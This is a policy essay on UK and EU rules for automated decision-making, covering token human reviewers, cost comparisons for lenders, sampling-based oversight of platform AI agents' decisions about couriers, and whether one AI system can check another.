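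Regulators and campaigners have objected to looser rules for years. When the government considered removing the right to human review in 2021, the ICO replied that this was not in people's interests and would probably reduce trust in AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021). The Act of 2025 kept a right to human intervention, which answers part of that objection. In *Briefing* (2025), delli Santi, writing for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, told MPs that the bill still removed important protections. A participant in the House of Lords debate warned in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the proposals could diminish people's rights when software decides on loans and jobs.

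The European Commission presents its Digital Omnibus as a simplification of EU digital law. The proposal's wider contract exception would give banks more certainty about when they may automate decisions. EDRi objects that a permission would replace a prohibition. This matters most for people who never complain, because a prohibition protects them without their having to act.

Rights to challenge a decision also need enforcement. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the authority found, among other things, that Foodinho had automated decisions under the contract exception without providing the required safeguards. The permissive approach would gain support if most people who received a wrong decision learned of their rights, used them and won. Testing this would require checking a random sample of unchallenged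 decisions as well as counting successful challenges.

### Why a token human can pay

When a law attaches special safeguards only to solely automated decisions, controllers benefit from adding a person, whatever that person does. Suppose a lender's software decides 10,000 applications a month. If applicants knew their rights, 120 of those refused would ask for a review, and each review would take half an hour. The table compares the lender's options under British law.

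| Arrangement | Staff time per month | Special safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides, and applicants can ask for review | 60 hours | Apply |
| Token reviewer, 10 seconds per application | 28 hours | Apply in law, but the lender behaves as if they did not |
| Genuine reviewer, 15 minutes per application | 2,500 hours | Do not apply |

A token reviewer costs the least, as long as nobody finds out. Applicants are unlikely to, because the GDPR gives them no right to be told about the person in the loop, as Lazcoz and de Hert note. Samiul Huq describes a gap in the safeguards that also affects genuine review. Because of this gap, an applicant whose reviewer reads the file but trusts the score too much has fewer express rights than one whom the software refused directly.

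Permissive rules give organisations less reason to fake human review, because there is usually no ban on automated decisions to avoid. If this incentive matters much, token reviews should have become rarer in Britain since February 2026. Nobody appears to have measured this yet, although the ICO mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The ICO in 2021 and delli Santi in 2025 both suggested extending the protections to partly automated decisions. The lender's token reviewer would then add 28 hours to the 60, and the lender would have no reason to keep her. A lender with genuine reviewers would need about 2% more staff time. Almost every office decision involves some software, however, so the law would need a threshold, such as material influence on the outcome. Lawyers would argue about that threshold as they now argue about "meaningful".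 But a controller can more easily test how much a score changes its decisions than prove what a reviewer was thinking.

### When there are millions of small decisions

An AI agent can make far more decisions than any staff could review. If a delivery platform's agents make a million decisions a day about which courier gets which order, reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 2,800 hours every day, or about 350 people working eight-hour shifts.

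Most of these decisions are too small to have a significant effect, so the special rules would not cover them individually. Together they can still cost a courier a fifth of her income. To notice this loss, an overseer would have to review the courier's whole month rather than single orders. This is feasible if the platform picks out couriers whose income has dropped sharply. Reviewing 1,000 such couriers for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours a month.

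A person can still review each case before a rare and serious decision, such as closing an account. But an agent could gradually stop offering a courier work without ever closing her account, so the platform would need to define in advance when a run of small decisions counts as a serious one. For other decisions, the EDPS accepts sampling where reviewing every one is impractical. It recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain, and openness about how the organisation chooses them. Sampling can help correct the system, but most couriers would not have their own case reviewed.

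If platforms found and repaired most of the harm to individual couriers within days, that would be good evidence for human oversight. If couriers usually had to discover the harm themselves, lawmakers would have reason to limit what AI agents may decide.

### Whether one AI system can check another

A second AI system could examine all million decisions. It would not count as human oversight under the EDPS definition, which requires at least one person, or as human involvement under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, but it could help a human overseer decide where to look. Laux's transparency principle, as the EDPS summarises it, allows for this use of AI, since it says organisations should disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI and what data and methods it uses.

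Suppose 1% of the million decisions are wrong, and the checking system flags 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. People then review 18,900 cases, of which 9,000 are errors. At six minutes per case, this takes 1,890 hours a day, compared with 100,000 hours for reviewing everything. The other 1,000 wrong decisions go through without human review. Any unflagged decision with a significant effect is still solely automated.

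The 90% may also be too optimistic. Two systems that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that a decision is right. A controller could test for this by including real errors from the first system among the cases to be checked. It should compare the checking system, human overseers and both together on the same cases.

If the only aim is to reduce errors, a checking system that passes such a test is as good as a person with the same results. But it does less for someone who wants a human to hear her explanation, and it cannot take over the controller's responsibility. Lawmakers could therefore encourage AI checks as an extra safeguard without counting them as human involvement. If these checks did count, the lender could replace its token reviewer with a second program that approved all 10,000 decisions in minutes.
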